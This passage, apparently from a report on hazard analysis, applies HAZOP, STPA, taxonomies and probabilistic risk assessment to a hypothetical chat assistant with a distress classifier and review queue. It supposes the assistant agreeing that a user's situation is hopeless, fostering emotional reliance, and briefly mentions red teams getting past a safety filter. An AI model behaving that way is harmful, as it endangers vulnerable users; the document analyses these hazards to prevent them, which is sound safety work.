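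| Late: the flag arrives after the user has logged off | Too few reviewers at night; the classifier runs only at the end of a conversation | The reviewer can send a message, but the user may not see it | None | Run the classifier during conversations; restrict the assistant automatically if no reviewer responds in time |
| Other than: the flag names the wrong user | An account merge mixes up two identifiers | The person in distress gets no help, and a reviewer may restrict a stranger's account | Reviewers can compare the account with the conversation | Make the software attach both in one step and reject mismatches |
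| More: too many flags arrive | An update makes the classifier more sensitive; bad news upsets many users | The queue grows and reviewers start to skim | Reviewers can call in colleagues | Sort flags by urgency; let the head of the review team block a classifier update |

The deviation in the last row can cause the one in the second row. If reviewers clear 40 flags an hour and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 an hour. After six hours, 120 flags are waiting, and a new flag will wait three hours instead of five minutes. No component has failed, and a test that sent a single flag through the system would have passed.

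Guidewords that seem pointless can still reveal hazards. For example, applying "early" to a classifier that flags conversations for review shows that a flag can come too soon. If it arrives when the user has typed only two gloomy sentences, the reviewer may see nothing alarming and close it. When the user gets to the worst part ten minutes later, the system doesn't raise another flag because it has already raised one for that conversation. Whether this can happen depends on a design decision in the queue software that the classifier's developers may not know about.

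### What a full study costs

The number of combinations is the number of nodes multiplied by the parameters for each node and by the guidewords. If the chat company's system has 12 nodes with five parameters each, and the leader uses all 11 guidewords, the calculation is:

12 × 5 × 11 = 660 combinations

Many of these combinations make no sense. IEC treats them as a matrix and has the leader generally decide beforehand which cells to use. Crawley describes teams in the 1980s that skipped this step, applied every guideword to every parameter, and objected if the leader left out a meaningless combination. If the chat company's leader strikes out 60% of the cells, 264 remain. At ten minutes each, they take 44 hours, or 264 person-hours for a team of six. The team can't fit this into one week by working long days. Crawley warns that mental fatigue can set in within five minutes, and that the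 leader should then stop the session, even halfway through a node.

The company also ships several updates a month, and IEC expects teams to review a study when the design changes. If an update affects five of the 12 nodes, the team has to revisit only about 110 combinations, which takes around 18 hours. Three updates a month would therefore require about 54 hours of meetings, more than a full working week. Most software companies would be reluctant to do this, and a sensible compromise might be to use HAZOP for the nodes where a failure could kill someone and SWIFT for the rest. The Ministry of Defence's guidance on SWIFT suggests a similar split.

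### HAZOP for software and machine learning

Engineers have applied HAZOP to software for years, and the IEC includes programmable electronic systems among HAZOP's uses. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) applies guidewords to diagrams in UML, a notation that software engineers use to show how people and parts of a system interact. The diagrams give analysts a more definite set of things to examine. This matters because a study can produce doubtful results if its boundary is vague or it has too many or too few guidewords.

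Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) developed *CV-HAZOP*, the most thorough published adaptation of HAZOP to machine perception, to determine which situations a set of test images should include. They built a general model of computer vision and applied guidewords to its parts. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, for example, "more" applied to the number of light sources suggests a scene with too few shadows, which could confuse an algorithm that relies on them. Nine experts worked on the analysis over a year and produced more than 900 entries, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger.

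Zendel and colleagues then checked the list by annotating two popular collections of test images, Middlebury and KITTI, to see how many of the hazards appeared in them. They also ran six stereo-matching algorithms, which estimate depth from pairs of images, and found that the algorithms did clearly worse where a listed hazard was present. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, a later account of the work, reports that the drop in performance was statistically significant and that existing datasets mostly contain standard situations, with few of the hazards. An algorithm could therefore score well on these datasets and still fail on images with glare or reflections.

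The drop in performance is good evidence that the listed hazards are real difficulties, though it can't show how many the experts missed. The work also suggests that a company can use a HAZOP it has already done to check what its tests cover, at little extra cost. The chat company could count how many of its test conversations include an outdated note or a late flag. If none do, a high score on those tests is little evidence that the system can handle either hazard.

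Other researchers have changed the method itself. Molloy (2022) chose guidewords for the perception systems of autonomous vehicles and illustrated them with a partial analysis of a road vehicle. The guidewords cover both the environment and the ways machine learning can fail. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) holds that systems with learned components are too complex to apply HAZOP to directly. It instead describes the system at several levels, applies HAZOP to each one, and then works out how a cause at one level relates to a hazard at another. For the chat company, one level might be the classifier's training data and another the flag queue. Missing slang in the training data is then a hazard at the first level and a cause of "no flag" at the second.

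Less guidance exists for language models. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) catalogues strategies for systems built on language models and lists HAZOP among those that don't depend on probabilities. This is useful because a PHA needs at least a rough probability for each hazard, and a new chat product has little history to base one on. *Stories and Computing* describes an ethical version of HAZOP that applies guidewords to the features of public-facing robots to find ethical hazards, and it can also be used on AI without a body. This version might cover harms like lost privacy that the military severity scale converts into money.

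### When there is no stated design intent

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that HAZOP assumes accidents come from deviations from what designers or operators intended. The flag was easy to analyse because its purpose is easy to write down, but the assistant's replies are much harder. Suppose the parameter is "agreement with the user" and the guideword is "more". The team first needs to know how much agreement the designer intended, and for a general-purpose model there is usually no answer. The same model drafts contracts, practises Spanish with tourists and talks to people who can't sleep, and the right amount of agreement differs in each case.

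Older industries have a milder version of this problem. IEC warns that the value of a study depends on a complete and accurate description of the design, including its intent, and acknowledges that most documented intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions. Crawley describes a 1984 HAZOP for the Clyde platform in the North Sea, which found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a vessel that removes gas from drilling mud. Engineers deepened the seal to suit the rock they expected to drill through. The equivalent vessel on the Deepwater Horizon rig was an off-the-shelf item with no design parameters, and gas blew out its seal into the drilling area. Crawley thinks the changes made on Clyde could have reduced the damage, and possibly the total loss. Crawley advocates the method and is judging with hindsight, but a team can hardly look for deviations in a component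 that nobody designed for the job.

Open-ended instructions make hazard analysis harder. According to *ARGOS* (2026), existing tools that use language models to automate the analysis start from a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". This fails when the robot does whatever users ask. If it brings a toddler a pair of scissors, it may have performed both functions correctly, so checking them for failures would miss the hazard. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty at the planning stage, when a team has to define an AI system's intended application, operating conditions and boundaries. They note that most AI risk standards were written before general-purpose models.

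The usual reply is to analyse a deployment instead of the bare model. Under the University of York's guidance on autonomous vehicles, engineers describe the vehicle's functions and the scenarios it will operate in, identify possible deviations, and work out which are dangerous in each scenario. The chat company can do the same for its flags, memory and releases without knowing everything the model can do. This works well for a company that offers a homework tutor, but less well for one that offers an assistant to anybody for any purpose, because that deployment is nearly as open-ended as the model. A developer that sells access to a bare model also can't carry out the analysis for customers it doesn't know.

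A second reply is that a design intent can be a range, which IEC's definition allows. A team therefore doesn't have to specify the ideal response to a distressed user. It can set limits, such as never agreeing that a person's situation is hopeless, and look for ways the system might exceed them. Writing the limits may itself reveal that the review team and the model's trainers want different things. But the limits cover only what the team has thought of, and a long enough list of them starts to resemble the fixed lists that the search was supposed to improve on.

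Neither reply helps much with emotional reliance. Every node can meet its intent every night: the memory stores accurate notes, the assistant answers kindly, and the classifier correctly finds no crisis. Yet after six months the user has stopped calling friends. The team could have used guidewords to find a deviation here only if someone had thought to include "hours per week" as a parameter and set an intended range for it. PHA handles this case better because its hazards are conditions, which need not involve a deviation. But its prompts are broader, so the team depends more on someone thinking of reliance.

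### Teams and combinations

ICI wanted a method that depended less on who took part, but only partly succeeded. IEC still requires specialists with "intuition and good judgement", and the Ministry of Defence's guidance lists dependence on the leader and the team as a weakness of both HAZOP and SWIFT. In health care, *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) notes that earlier research had found some similar methods unreliable. At the chat company, for example, a team without a night-shift reviewer might never learn that flags pile up at three in the morning.

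The ASEMS Online guidance claims that HAZOP "should identify all hazardous deviations from the design intent", which seems too strong. Crawley describes an investigation into why a water tank on an offshore platform collapsed. Investigators visited the site and interviewed staff, but the cause remained unclear. They then carried out a HAZOP, and one guideword led a team member to realise that water trapped in a sloping vent pipe could have sealed it and created a vacuum. Crawley says an ordinary HAZOP would "probably not" have caught this before the accident. An ordinary HAZOP would have used the same guideword, but the investigators already knew that the tank had collapsed and kept looking until they could explain it.

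A company can reduce its dependence on the team by training the leader, reviewing past incidents before the first session and including people who do the work. Language models could also suggest deviations, or at least fill in the routine cells. *ARGOS* accepts that such tools make hazard analysis more efficient, but objects that they keep the analysis's fixed list of functions.

HAZOP still has a weakness, which is that it examines one deviation at a time. A late flag may be tolerable if the assistant handles the conversation well, and a bad reply based on old notes may be tolerable if a reviewer steps in within five minutes. If both happen, a person in crisis gets a harmful reply while no reviewer is watching. Examining every pair of deviations would be impractical. The 264 deviations in the earlier calculation make 34,716 pairs, which at ten minutes each would take about three years of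 full-time meetings.

Engineers usually turn to fault tree analysis for this, as the ministry's guidance suggests. They start with one bad outcome and work backwards, using logic gates to show which failures must happen together. If harmful replies occur in one of every 1,000 conversations with distressed users, and reviewers are late in one of every 20, the two coincide in one of every 20,000 if they are independent. They may well not be, because a single update could make the assistant agree more readily and change its wording in a way that causes classifier errors. If every harmful reply then came with a late review, the rate would be one in 1,000, or 20 times higher. The tree can show such a shared cause only if someone has already identified it.

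Fault trees are also built around failures, but nothing had failed in the overloaded queue. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) argues that interactions among components that all work as designed are causing losses more often. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find such losses by examining the commands and feedback that pass between people and machines.

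## Systems-theoretic process analysis and its use on AI

In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, proposed that an accident can happen even when every part of a system works as designed, because nothing adequately controls how the parts affect one another. She named this model STAMP (systems-theoretic accident model and processes). Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) applies the model to a system before anything has gone wrong.

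### Accidents without a broken part

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal, but the software requirements didn't mention it, perhaps because the landing software wasn't supposed to be running at that point. Its developers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The software received a false signal and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. More reliable sensors or processors wouldn't have helped, because the ones on board were working normally.

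*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a control loop to explain a lander crash. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its information, right or wrong, about the state of the process. In the crash, vibration in the lander's legs produced false feedback, so the computer's process model indicated that the lander was on the ground. The computer then gave a command that would have been safe if the lander had landed.

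According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing parts separately is enough if they behave the same alone as together and there are no feedback loops between them. The chat company's system doesn't meet these conditions, because the assistant's replies affect what the user writes next, which the classifier then has to judge. Leveson and Thomas count HAZOP among the older methods that follow chains of events, although a HAZOP team can notice some interactions, as it did with the overloaded review queue.

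### Losses and hazards

The first step is to agree on the losses to prevent. A loss can involve anything stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose. Leveson and Thomas include death, injury and pollution, as well as leaks of sensitive information and damage to reputation. This definition is broader than the definition of harm in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

STPA's definition of a hazard, however, is narrower than Guide 51's "potential source of harm". It is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must describe the whole system, and the designers or operators must have some control over it. At a nuclear plant, for example, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards a city is part of the environment. The chat assistant's old notes are a hazard under Guide 51 but only a possible cause of one in STPA.

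A hazard must also be a state that people want to prevent. "A user in distress talks to the assistant" doesn't qualify, because this is part of ordinary use. Leveson and Thomas also warn against naming a component's failure as a hazard. If the chat company listed "the classifier fails", its staff might overlook cases where the classifier flags a crisis and nobody responds.

Leveson and Thomas suggest having no more than seven to ten hazards at this level. The chat company might start with four:

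| Hazard | Loss | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1: The service carries on a conversation with a user in crisis when no reviewer can step in within five minutes | Death or injury | It must not carry on such a conversation unless a reviewer can step in within five minutes |
| H2: The service encourages a user to self-harm | Death or injury | It must not encourage self-harm |
| H3: The service reveals one user's notes to another | Privacy | It must keep each user's notes from other users |
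| H4: The service displaces a user's contact with other people | Friendships | It must not displace contact with other people |

Each constraint inverts the hazard. Analysts can add a second kind of constraint for when prevention fails. For H1, this might say that if a user in crisis has waited more than five minutes, staff must find out and the assistant must start responding more cautiously.

### The control structure

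In the second step, analysts draw the system as a hierarchy of control loops, with commands running downwards and feedback running upwards. In the chat company's structure, managers at the top set release dates and decide how many reviewers to employ. The release team and the review team are on the next level. The release team ships updates to the assistant, the memory and the classifier, and can withdraw them. The review team can restrict the assistant for one user. The assistant is at the bottom, where it talks with the user and receives notes from the memory.

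The feedback is less complete. The classifier sends flags to the review team, the release team receives test scores and complaints, and managers see how many hours people spend with the assistant. The diagram shows which commands and feedback people and software can send, without implying that anyone obeys the commands or that the feedback is accurate.

Leveson and Thomas find missing feedback by starting from what each controller is responsible for. In their aircraft example, a computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs feedback on whether the aircraft is skidding, which wheel speeds can provide. Similarly, the release team has to avoid shipping an update that leaves users in crisis without a reviewer, so it needs to know how many flags the new version causes and how long flags are waiting. The review team has these figures, but the diagram has no arrow for sending them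 to the release team.

Missing feedback can also change how people act without their noticing. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals often broke, although the certified aircraft used the same pedals. A real aircraft dips slightly as it stops, but the simulator didn't show this, so pilots braked harder and for longer than necessary. Stronger pedals would have left this cause in place, but changing the simulator's software would have given pilots the feedback they needed.

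Drawing the control structure can be enough to find a gap. In Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, one structure had only four boxes, and the team noticed at once that one controller lacked feedback it needed to make decisions. Holthaus says a typical structure for a Google system has 10 to 15 boxes. Software engineers more commonly use diagrams that show how data moves between components but not which component controls which, and these soon become too tangled to search.

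### Four ways to ship an update unsafely

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, list four types: a required command is not given, the command given is wrong or inadequate, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long.

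Shipping an update is usually harmless, so the description has to include the context. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe an unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the command, the type, the context and the hazard. The release team's command to ship an update produces at least one example of each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
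| Not given | The team does not ship a corrected classifier when the current one misses common slang for distress | H1 |
| Given | The team ships an update to all users when reviewers cannot handle the extra flags it will cause | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The team ships a new memory format before the assistant can read it correctly, so notes from merged accounts get mixed up | H3 |
| Wrong duration | The team keeps a trial of a new assistant running after it has started agreeing with users that things are hopeless | H2 |

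A company that assesses safety only before a release could easily miss the first row, because nobody fills in the form when there is no release. The team can also turn each row into a constraint by inverting it, as with the hazards.

### From an unsafe command to a constraint

The fourth step is to work out loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give the unsafe command or why a safe one might have no effect. For the second row, analysts would ask why the release team ships an update that the reviewers can't cope with.

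Suppose the new assistant is warmer than the old one. Users confide in it more, and the classifier, working correctly, raises twice as many flags per user. Before the update, the reviewers received 30 flags an hour and could clear 40. The release team first gives the update to 10% of users. The old version produces 27 flags an hour and the new one six, or 33 in total. The reviewers keep up, nobody complains, and the team ships the update to everyone. The reviewers then receive 60 flags an hour, and the queue keeps growing. Soon a user in crisis is talking to the assistant with no reviewer available, which is hazard H1, and the loss occurs if the conversation goes badly.

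The queue would have started to grow only once more than a third of users had the update, so it would not have grown in a trial at 10%. The problem could still have been predicted from the trial, because six flags an hour from a tenth of users implies 60 an hour from all of them. The review team's software recorded the flag rate, but the release team had only test scores and complaints.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss sort scenarios into four kinds. In one, which includes the warmer assistant, a controller receives wrong feedback or none. In another, the controller itself behaves wrongly. For instance, the release team might have the queue figures but ship anyway because managers had promised a date. In a third, a command fails to arrive. The team might halt the update at 10%, but the halt never reaches the servers in one region. In the last, the command arrives but isn't carried out. For instance,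 a bug might make the servers keep installing the update after they receive the halt.

For the warmer assistant, the constraint might read: "The release team must not extend an update to more users than the review team can cover within five minutes per flag." Leveson and Thomas advise against writing a particular solution into a constraint, since a better one may exist. The chat company could send the queue figures to the release team, hire more reviewers, or make the assistant more cautious when the queue is long. The HAZOP had already shown that too many flags could arrive, and the STPA traces this overload to a decision and to information that the people making it lacked.

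### Google's use on software

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to Klein (2025). Its engineers had usually investigated outages by tracing a timeline back to a root cause. In Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein contrasts this approach with treating an accident as a control problem.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 account from Google of a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Had they done the analysis at the start, it "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a modest amount of work, though it rests on a judgement about what would have happened. Thomas, one of the two people credited with the account, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

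Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 outage that closely resembles the trouble at the chat company. Google gives some of its internal software a quota of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less. The figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it calculated a smaller quota, as its designers intended. The software delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received notice of it, and the cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

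Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the rightsizer's algorithm and much less to the complicated calculation that supplied its input. The service was in danger for weeks before anything broke. This delay also shows why it can be useful to define a hazard as a state of the system, since staff looking for that state would have had plenty of time to act. However, Falzone and Treynor Sloss present the analysis together with the outage, and a scenario is easier to recognise when the outcome is known.

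Their later results are stronger evidence. Google's analysts have used STPA on some of its most complex systems and found hundreds of scenarios before they led to outages. Each analysis took "engineer-weeks". Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't estimate how many of the scenarios would have caused an outage, or how many the engineers would have found anyway. Google evidently considers the method worth spreading, since its staff ran a public course in March 2026 on finding outages that occur even though all the software meets its specification (Klein, Barroso and Holtaus, *STPA for Software Workshop*, 2026).

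### Use on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA works on AI by applying it to three quite different systems. The first was a linear regression model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second, in Canada, used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, with no human in the loop. For the third, they studied text-to-image models in general, as artists use them to make storyboards for videos.

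The lead author carried out all three analyses. The sepsis warning analysis relied mainly on a meeting with the developers and a published paper. The insulin case involved monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months, and the image case drew on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The lead author then followed the handbook's four steps and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for each system, around stages such as data collection, model development and use, and made a control diagram for each boundary, nine in all.

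They identified 14 losses across the three cases. Only two were deaths or injuries, while seven concerned performance, including wasted time and damaged reputations, and five were social harms such as lost privacy or creativity. The unsafe control actions also varied. The insulin pump might not release enough insulin, developers might set a safety filter's threshold badly, or a team might receive its safety requirements too late to meet them before launch.

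In the sepsis case, a workplace rule can change the control structure without any change to the model's code. If doctors may ignore the model's warning, it is feedback, and they remain in control. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the warning becomes a command, and the model in effect controls the doctors. An audit could find the model's accuracy acceptable, but a doctor who trusted it too much or misread an alert could still misdiagnose a baby.

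Several loss scenarios involved missing feedback between teams. Developers often train a model on a dataset that another group put together, and have no way to report problems back. In other scenarios, a user misunderstood what the system could do. Rismani and colleagues also describe a class of scenario, which they call unique to AI, in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system faster than its safeguards. The chat company's classifier, tuned to the old assistant's conversations, would be an example. "Unique" seems too strong, since ordinary software also outgrows its safeguards. But retraining can change a model's behaviour in ways that no developer specified, which makes the problem harder to anticipate.

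Rismani and colleagues drew on these cases to write a guideline called PHASE (process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems), which they revised after trying it with graduate students. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but adds social harms to the losses. Analysts can treat a model as a controller in one setting and a controlled process in another, and they also consider changes over time. The worked example is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The analysis covers the judge who uses the prediction as well as the data and the model, so it includes both "the judge misunderstands the prediction" and "the model is inaccurate".

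The study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI without changing the method much, but weaker evidence that they will find new hazards. Rismani and colleagues didn't compare their results with what the development teams already knew, and some of the hazards, such as models that nobody can interpret, were already well documented. None of the three cases involved an AI agent that plans and carries out long tasks. Mylius applied STPA to a frontier AI deployment and found that it can identify causal factors that unstructured analysis may miss.

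### Objections and replies

#### Analyst effort

AI companies work fast, and STPA takes time. If the chat company's structure has 12 commands, the four types of unsafe control action give 48 questions. If half of these reveal something unsafe, and the team considers four kinds of scenario for each, it has 96 scenarios to discuss. At 20 minutes each, that is 32 hours of meetings, plus the time needed to draw the structure.

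Leveson and Thomas maintain that STPA costs much less than older methods. AI companies mostly don't use those methods, though, and Mylius accepts that STPA may cost more than their current practices. Mylius argues that the effort should be proportional to the harm, and that a team can save time by concentrating on one loss. The team would still need a detailed control structure, so it would save time mainly in the last two steps. Language models might also take over some of the routine work.

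Small analyses are possible too. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, for roughly 50 hours in total. The presenters called the result accurate but "not exhaustive", which seems a fair expectation for a small team.

Learning the method may be a bigger obstacle than using it. Mylius thinks that someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks. At Google, Holthaus found it very hard to teach people to draw useful control structures in two days. Google strongly supported STPA, but when it offered its engineers a three-day workshop on the whole method, only about half of those who registered attended, and most attendees didn't go on to analyse their own systems. An AI developer would probably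 need a few specialists to lead the work.

#### People choose the losses

STPA starts from a fixed list of its own, the losses that the analysis will cover. Leveson and Thomas say that managers, regulators or customers may choose these losses. If the chat company's managers choose only death and injury, H4 (the displacement of friendships) disappears from the table and nobody looks for its causes.

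A list of losses differs from the risk lists in developers' safety frameworks. "Death or injury" covers any cause and has no minimum number of victims, whereas "cyberattack" specifies a cause. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to write down the losses they have explicitly excluded. Rismani and colleagues concede that their guideline can't force anyone to be thorough, but they argue that an explicit list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. This works only if someone outside the team can read the list.

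Once H4 is on the list, STPA can reveal more about emotional reliance than HAZOP could. In one scenario, managers see how many hours people spend with the assistant, treat an increase as a sign of success, and ask the release team for more updates like the last one. The command and the feedback both work as intended. But the company gets no feedback on whether its users still see their friends, so it can't tell a user who enjoys the product from one who has nobody else to talk to. A team could find this scenario without deciding in advance how many hours are too many.

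#### No probabilities

STPA produces scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Leveson and Thomas reply that such estimates assume failures happen at random, but failures involving software and people don't. The warmer assistant, for example, overloads the reviewers every time the release team ships it to everyone. Leveson and Thomas also cite a manufacturer's estimate that the cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight-hours, when two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Mylius adds that frontier AI has little past data to calculate from, so expert judgement may be the best method available.

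These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but a company with hundreds of scenarios still has to decide which to fix first. Leveson and Thomas rank results by the losses they lead to, so a fatal scenario that might happen once a century ranks the same as one that might happen every week. A team can add rough frequencies afterwards, and some are easy to measure, such as the number of flags per user in a trial. The company needs such estimates before it can judge whether a risk is acceptable.

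#### Where a general-purpose system ends

Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system boundary around the parts that designers can control. Developers control their data, tests and releases, but have much less control over what a model learns or what people do with it. Rismani and colleagues had this problem with the image models. A boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to show which hazards anyone could control, so they drew it around making and publishing one specific output. Within that boundary, an artist controls the prompt and the decision to publish, and the developer controls the safety filters.

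The chat company could likewise analyse a conversation with a user in distress first and tourists practising Spanish later. But someone has to choose which uses to analyse, and a harm in a use that nobody chose will go unnoticed. PHASE doesn't limit the number of boundaries, and Mylius expects that teams could reuse much of one analysis in the next. Both make it easier to cover more uses, but they don't help a team identify the ones it has missed.

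A developer that sells access to a bare model can't analyse its customers' deployments in this way, but it can analyse the commands it gives, such as replacing one version of the model with another. If the developer makes the model warmer without telling its customers, a customer's review team could face more flags than it can clear and not know why.

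## Methods adapted or built for general-purpose AI

Developers can also look for hazards by starting from the model. They can list its capabilities, run it through thousands of simulated conversations, and monitor what happens after release. Researchers have developed methods for each of these, some borrowed from nuclear power and aviation.

### Taxonomies as search aids

Many of the methods start from a taxonomy, which sorts risks or their causes into categories. Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 risk assessment techniques from several industries for *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) and picked three for identifying catastrophic risks from AI. In scenario analysis, staff imagine several futures and look for the risks in each. They use a fishbone diagram to work backwards from a bad event to its causes. The third technique is a taxonomy, which Koessler and Schuett recommend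 because an organisation that searches without any structure will probably miss risks.

A taxonomy can be most useful where it has a gap. Koessler and Schuett describe a grid from Google DeepMind that sorts accounts of AI catastrophe by technical cause and by the path to disaster. Some cells were empty, which gave researchers specific combinations to think about. The chat company could draw a smaller grid for harms from the assistant's replies:

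| Who gets hurt | In one conversation | Over many months |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The assistant agrees that things are hopeless | The user stops calling friends |
| Someone else | The assistant reveals a stranger's notes | The assistant agrees a little more each week that a neighbour is spying on the user |

Staff could probably fill three of these cells with hazards they already know. They might think of the neighbour only because the empty cell prompted them to consider who else could be hurt and how slowly the harm could develop.

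The grid covers only what the assistant writes, so it has no cell for a late flag, yet the team may feel that it has finished once the grid is full. Ziosi and colleagues warn about this false sense of completeness. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risk and to review them regularly, perhaps every three or six months. If two taxonomies each missed a fifth of all hazards, and their gaps were unrelated, together they would miss only one in 25. In practice the gaps probably overlap, since people who write taxonomies read each other's work. Taxonomies also take a lot of effort to write; one that Google DeepMind researchers made for language models has 23 authors.

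### Starting from aspects of the system

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely different chains of events are to damage a reactor core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, change its starting point. A reactor has pumps and valves with known failure rates, but nobody can break a neural network into parts like these. The assessors instead start from "aspects" of the AI system, which fall into four categories:

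| Category | What it covers | Example for the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Responding to people's feelings |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Knowledge of human psychology |
| Affordances | What the deployment lets the system do | Talking to 100 million people at any hour |
| Impact domains | Where the harm occurs | Users' mental health and friendships |

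The assessors also need a description of the system, including its intended uses and safeguards, and any available test results. The taxonomy divides the four categories into ten groups and about 60 aspects. It gives examples of hazards below the aspects, but assessors have to add their own for the system they are assessing. The upper levels therefore work much like HAZOP's guidewords.

One of the capabilities is "psychosocial navigation", which for the chat assistant would mean skill with people's feelings and relationships. In what Wisakanto and colleagues call bottleneck analysis, the assessors hold everything else about the system constant and ask what harm becomes possible if this skill reaches its highest plausible level. They then consider harms from both competence and incompetence. A very competent assistant might be such good company that users prefer it to their friends. An incompetent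 one might miss a goodbye message that a friend would recognise as a warning. In the worst case, which combines the two, the assistant is charming enough to become a user's only confidant and then misses the warning.

A hazard that comes from competence doesn't need a deviation, so this method can reach emotional reliance much more directly than HAZOP could.

Next, the assessors trace a path from the aspect to the harm:

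1. The assistant becomes very good at emotional conversation.
2. Some users find it easier to talk to than their friends.
3. They see their friends less, and after some months they mention their worst thoughts only to the assistant.
4. A user has a crisis that nobody else knows about.
5. The assistant replies badly, and the user dies.

The method includes a list of ways a risk can spread or grow between steps. "Entrainment" means that use of the system becomes compulsive or socially hard to give up, and "accumulation" means that small harms add up to a large one. Both would apply between the second and third steps. The assessors can also work backwards from the death and ask why nobody stepped in, which would lead them to consider the classifier and the review team as well as the absent friends.

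Finally, the assessors put each scenario into one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The top likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one starts beyond one in a trillion. To estimate a likelihood, they split the scenario into steps. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that, within a year, at least 1% of users come to confide in nobody but the assistant. If that happens, they put the chance that the company fails to notice and correct it at 50%. If the company does fail, they put the chance that at least ten of these users die after bad replies at 30%. The overall estimate is:

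0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.03, or 3%

All three figures are guesses, but estimating them separately shows where the company could act. If a monthly survey of users cut the chance of failing to notice from 50% to 10%, the overall estimate would fall to 0.6%. Test results can also replace some of the guesses. In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, a red team gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, and assessors could use that rate as partial evidence for one step of a path.

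The results go into a report card, a matrix that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning behind each estimate. The report card gives the highest risk level in each group of aspects, so that mild scenarios don't offset a serious one. But a team that writes 200 scenarios is more likely to include one very high estimate than a team that writes 20, so a more thorough search could make a system look more dangerous.

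Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, but the work still takes a lot of time. Aspects can also combine to cause harm, and assessing the roughly 1,800 pairs formed by 60 aspects would take about 150 hours at five minutes each. Lighter versions of the method stop at the ten groups, which would form only 45 pairs. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that assessors may fixate on the given categories and examples, that estimates for unprecedented events are subjective, and that outsiders may not have enough access to closed commercial systems.

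There is little evidence so far on how many hazards the method finds. Experts from high-risk fields reviewed it favourably, but in 2025 the workbook was still an early version in initial user testing, and Wisakanto and colleagues left studies of its coverage to future work. In a table comparing several methods, they rate probabilistic risk assessment high for coverage of threats to society and low for enforcing objectivity. The high rating for coverage is plausible, given how many prompts the method uses, but for now it is mostly a prediction.

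### From published risks to risk models

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a process that combines known risks with a search for new ones. Most of the team works at SaferAI, which used an earlier version of the framework to rate AI developers.

The process starts with published taxonomies and other literature. A developer may exclude a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it must document why. This reverses the burden of proof in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where a risk must meet five criteria to be listed. Emotional reliance would probably stay in scope, because it would be hard to show that scientists agree it is negligible.

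In open-ended red teaming, the developer's staff and outside testers look for unknown risks without being limited to predefined categories. Campos and colleagues want the testers to have enough expertise, time and access to the model, and they want developers to promise not to suppress outsiders' findings. They give the example of models that can read very long documents. A user can supply such a model with biological knowledge it did not learn in training, and a test of what it learned in training would miss this. Biological weapons were already on every developer's list, so in this case the open-ended search adds a new route to a listed harm. A developer may find this easier to act on than an entirely new category, since somebody is already responsible for the risk.

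The testers' findings go through several rounds of review, each more thorough than the last. For findings that look serious, staff build risk models, step-by-step scenarios of how the harm would happen. To build these, they combine fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from a cause. They then use the models to choose measurements for both the risk and the safeguards. The chat company might decide that if an update raises more than 35 flags an hour, the review team must show that it can answer 99% of them within five minutes.

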